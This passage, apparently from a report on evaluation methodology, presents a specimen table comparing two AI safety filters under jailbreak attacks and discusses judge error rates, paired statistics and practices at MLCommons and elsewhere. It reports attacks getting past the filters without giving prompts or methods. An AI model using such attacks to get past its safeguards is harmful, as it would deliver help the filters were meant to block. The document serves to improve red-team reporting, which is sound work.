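| Difference | 8 points in B's favour (95% interval 2.9 to 13.1) |
| Judges | Experts read every submitted answer without knowing which filter it had passed; an automated judge raised 8 false alarms on A and 26 on B, and would have reported 22% and 24% |
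| Conclusion | B did better than A, but neither met the standard (B's interval runs from 8% to 17%) |
| Severity | 9 of A's failures and 5 of B's gave help that free tools and ordinary requests to other models did not |
| Dispute | A's developer rejects 4 of the 40 failures; without them, B still leads by 6 points |
| Fix | In A version 2.2, the original attack worked on 4 requests and a new 40-hour attack on 30; original attack mostly blocked, wider failure unresolved |
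| Records | Auditors can see the full logs; the public version omits prompts and attack details |

The automated judge alone would have put the filters in the wrong order. The counts for individual requests are also worth including. A reader with only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate samples, which gives an interval of 0.9 to 15.1 points for the difference. Both filters were tested on the same requests, so the full counts narrow the interval to 2.9 to 13.1 points.

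The example report still leaves some doubt about the ranking. The team's earlier work on A may have helped it find more failures in A, so a team new to both filters should repeat the test. The company also cannot yet rank A's new version against B. The new attack on A succeeded on 15% of requests, but nobody has run a second 40-hour attack on B.

### Which practices are in use

Parts of the specimen resemble existing practice. MLCommons tests every request with and without an attack, publishes its judge's overall error rates, keeps full records and notifies developers. Anthropic runs an open channel for cyber jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it early-stage and dependent on developers' cooperation. The full clearinghouse and routine reporting of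 judge errors for each system are still only proposals. Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers rarely report judge errors this way.

The evidence that these practices lead to better decisions is mostly indirect. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 of their requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.20% of the ratings, which suggests that the requirements make sense to people who might use them. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested how effective the requirements are in real audits.

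There is better evidence that the practices change conclusions. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried an unaltered request as many times as the elaborate attacks were tried, most of the attacks' apparent advantage disappeared. A company that had read only the original study could have spent money defending against the wrong thing. But a more accurate report will not improve a decision if the reader looks only at the headline figure, or if the figures are too uncertain to act on. MLCommons warned that the judge's error rates in version 0.5 were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and those in version 1.0 remain above its target.

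Researchers could test whether full reports improve decisions. They could give one group of buyers full reports on pairs of defences and another group only the success rates, ask each buyer to choose a defence, and then attack all the defences again with new methods. If the first group more often chose the defences that held up, the extra work of writing full reports would be worthwhile.
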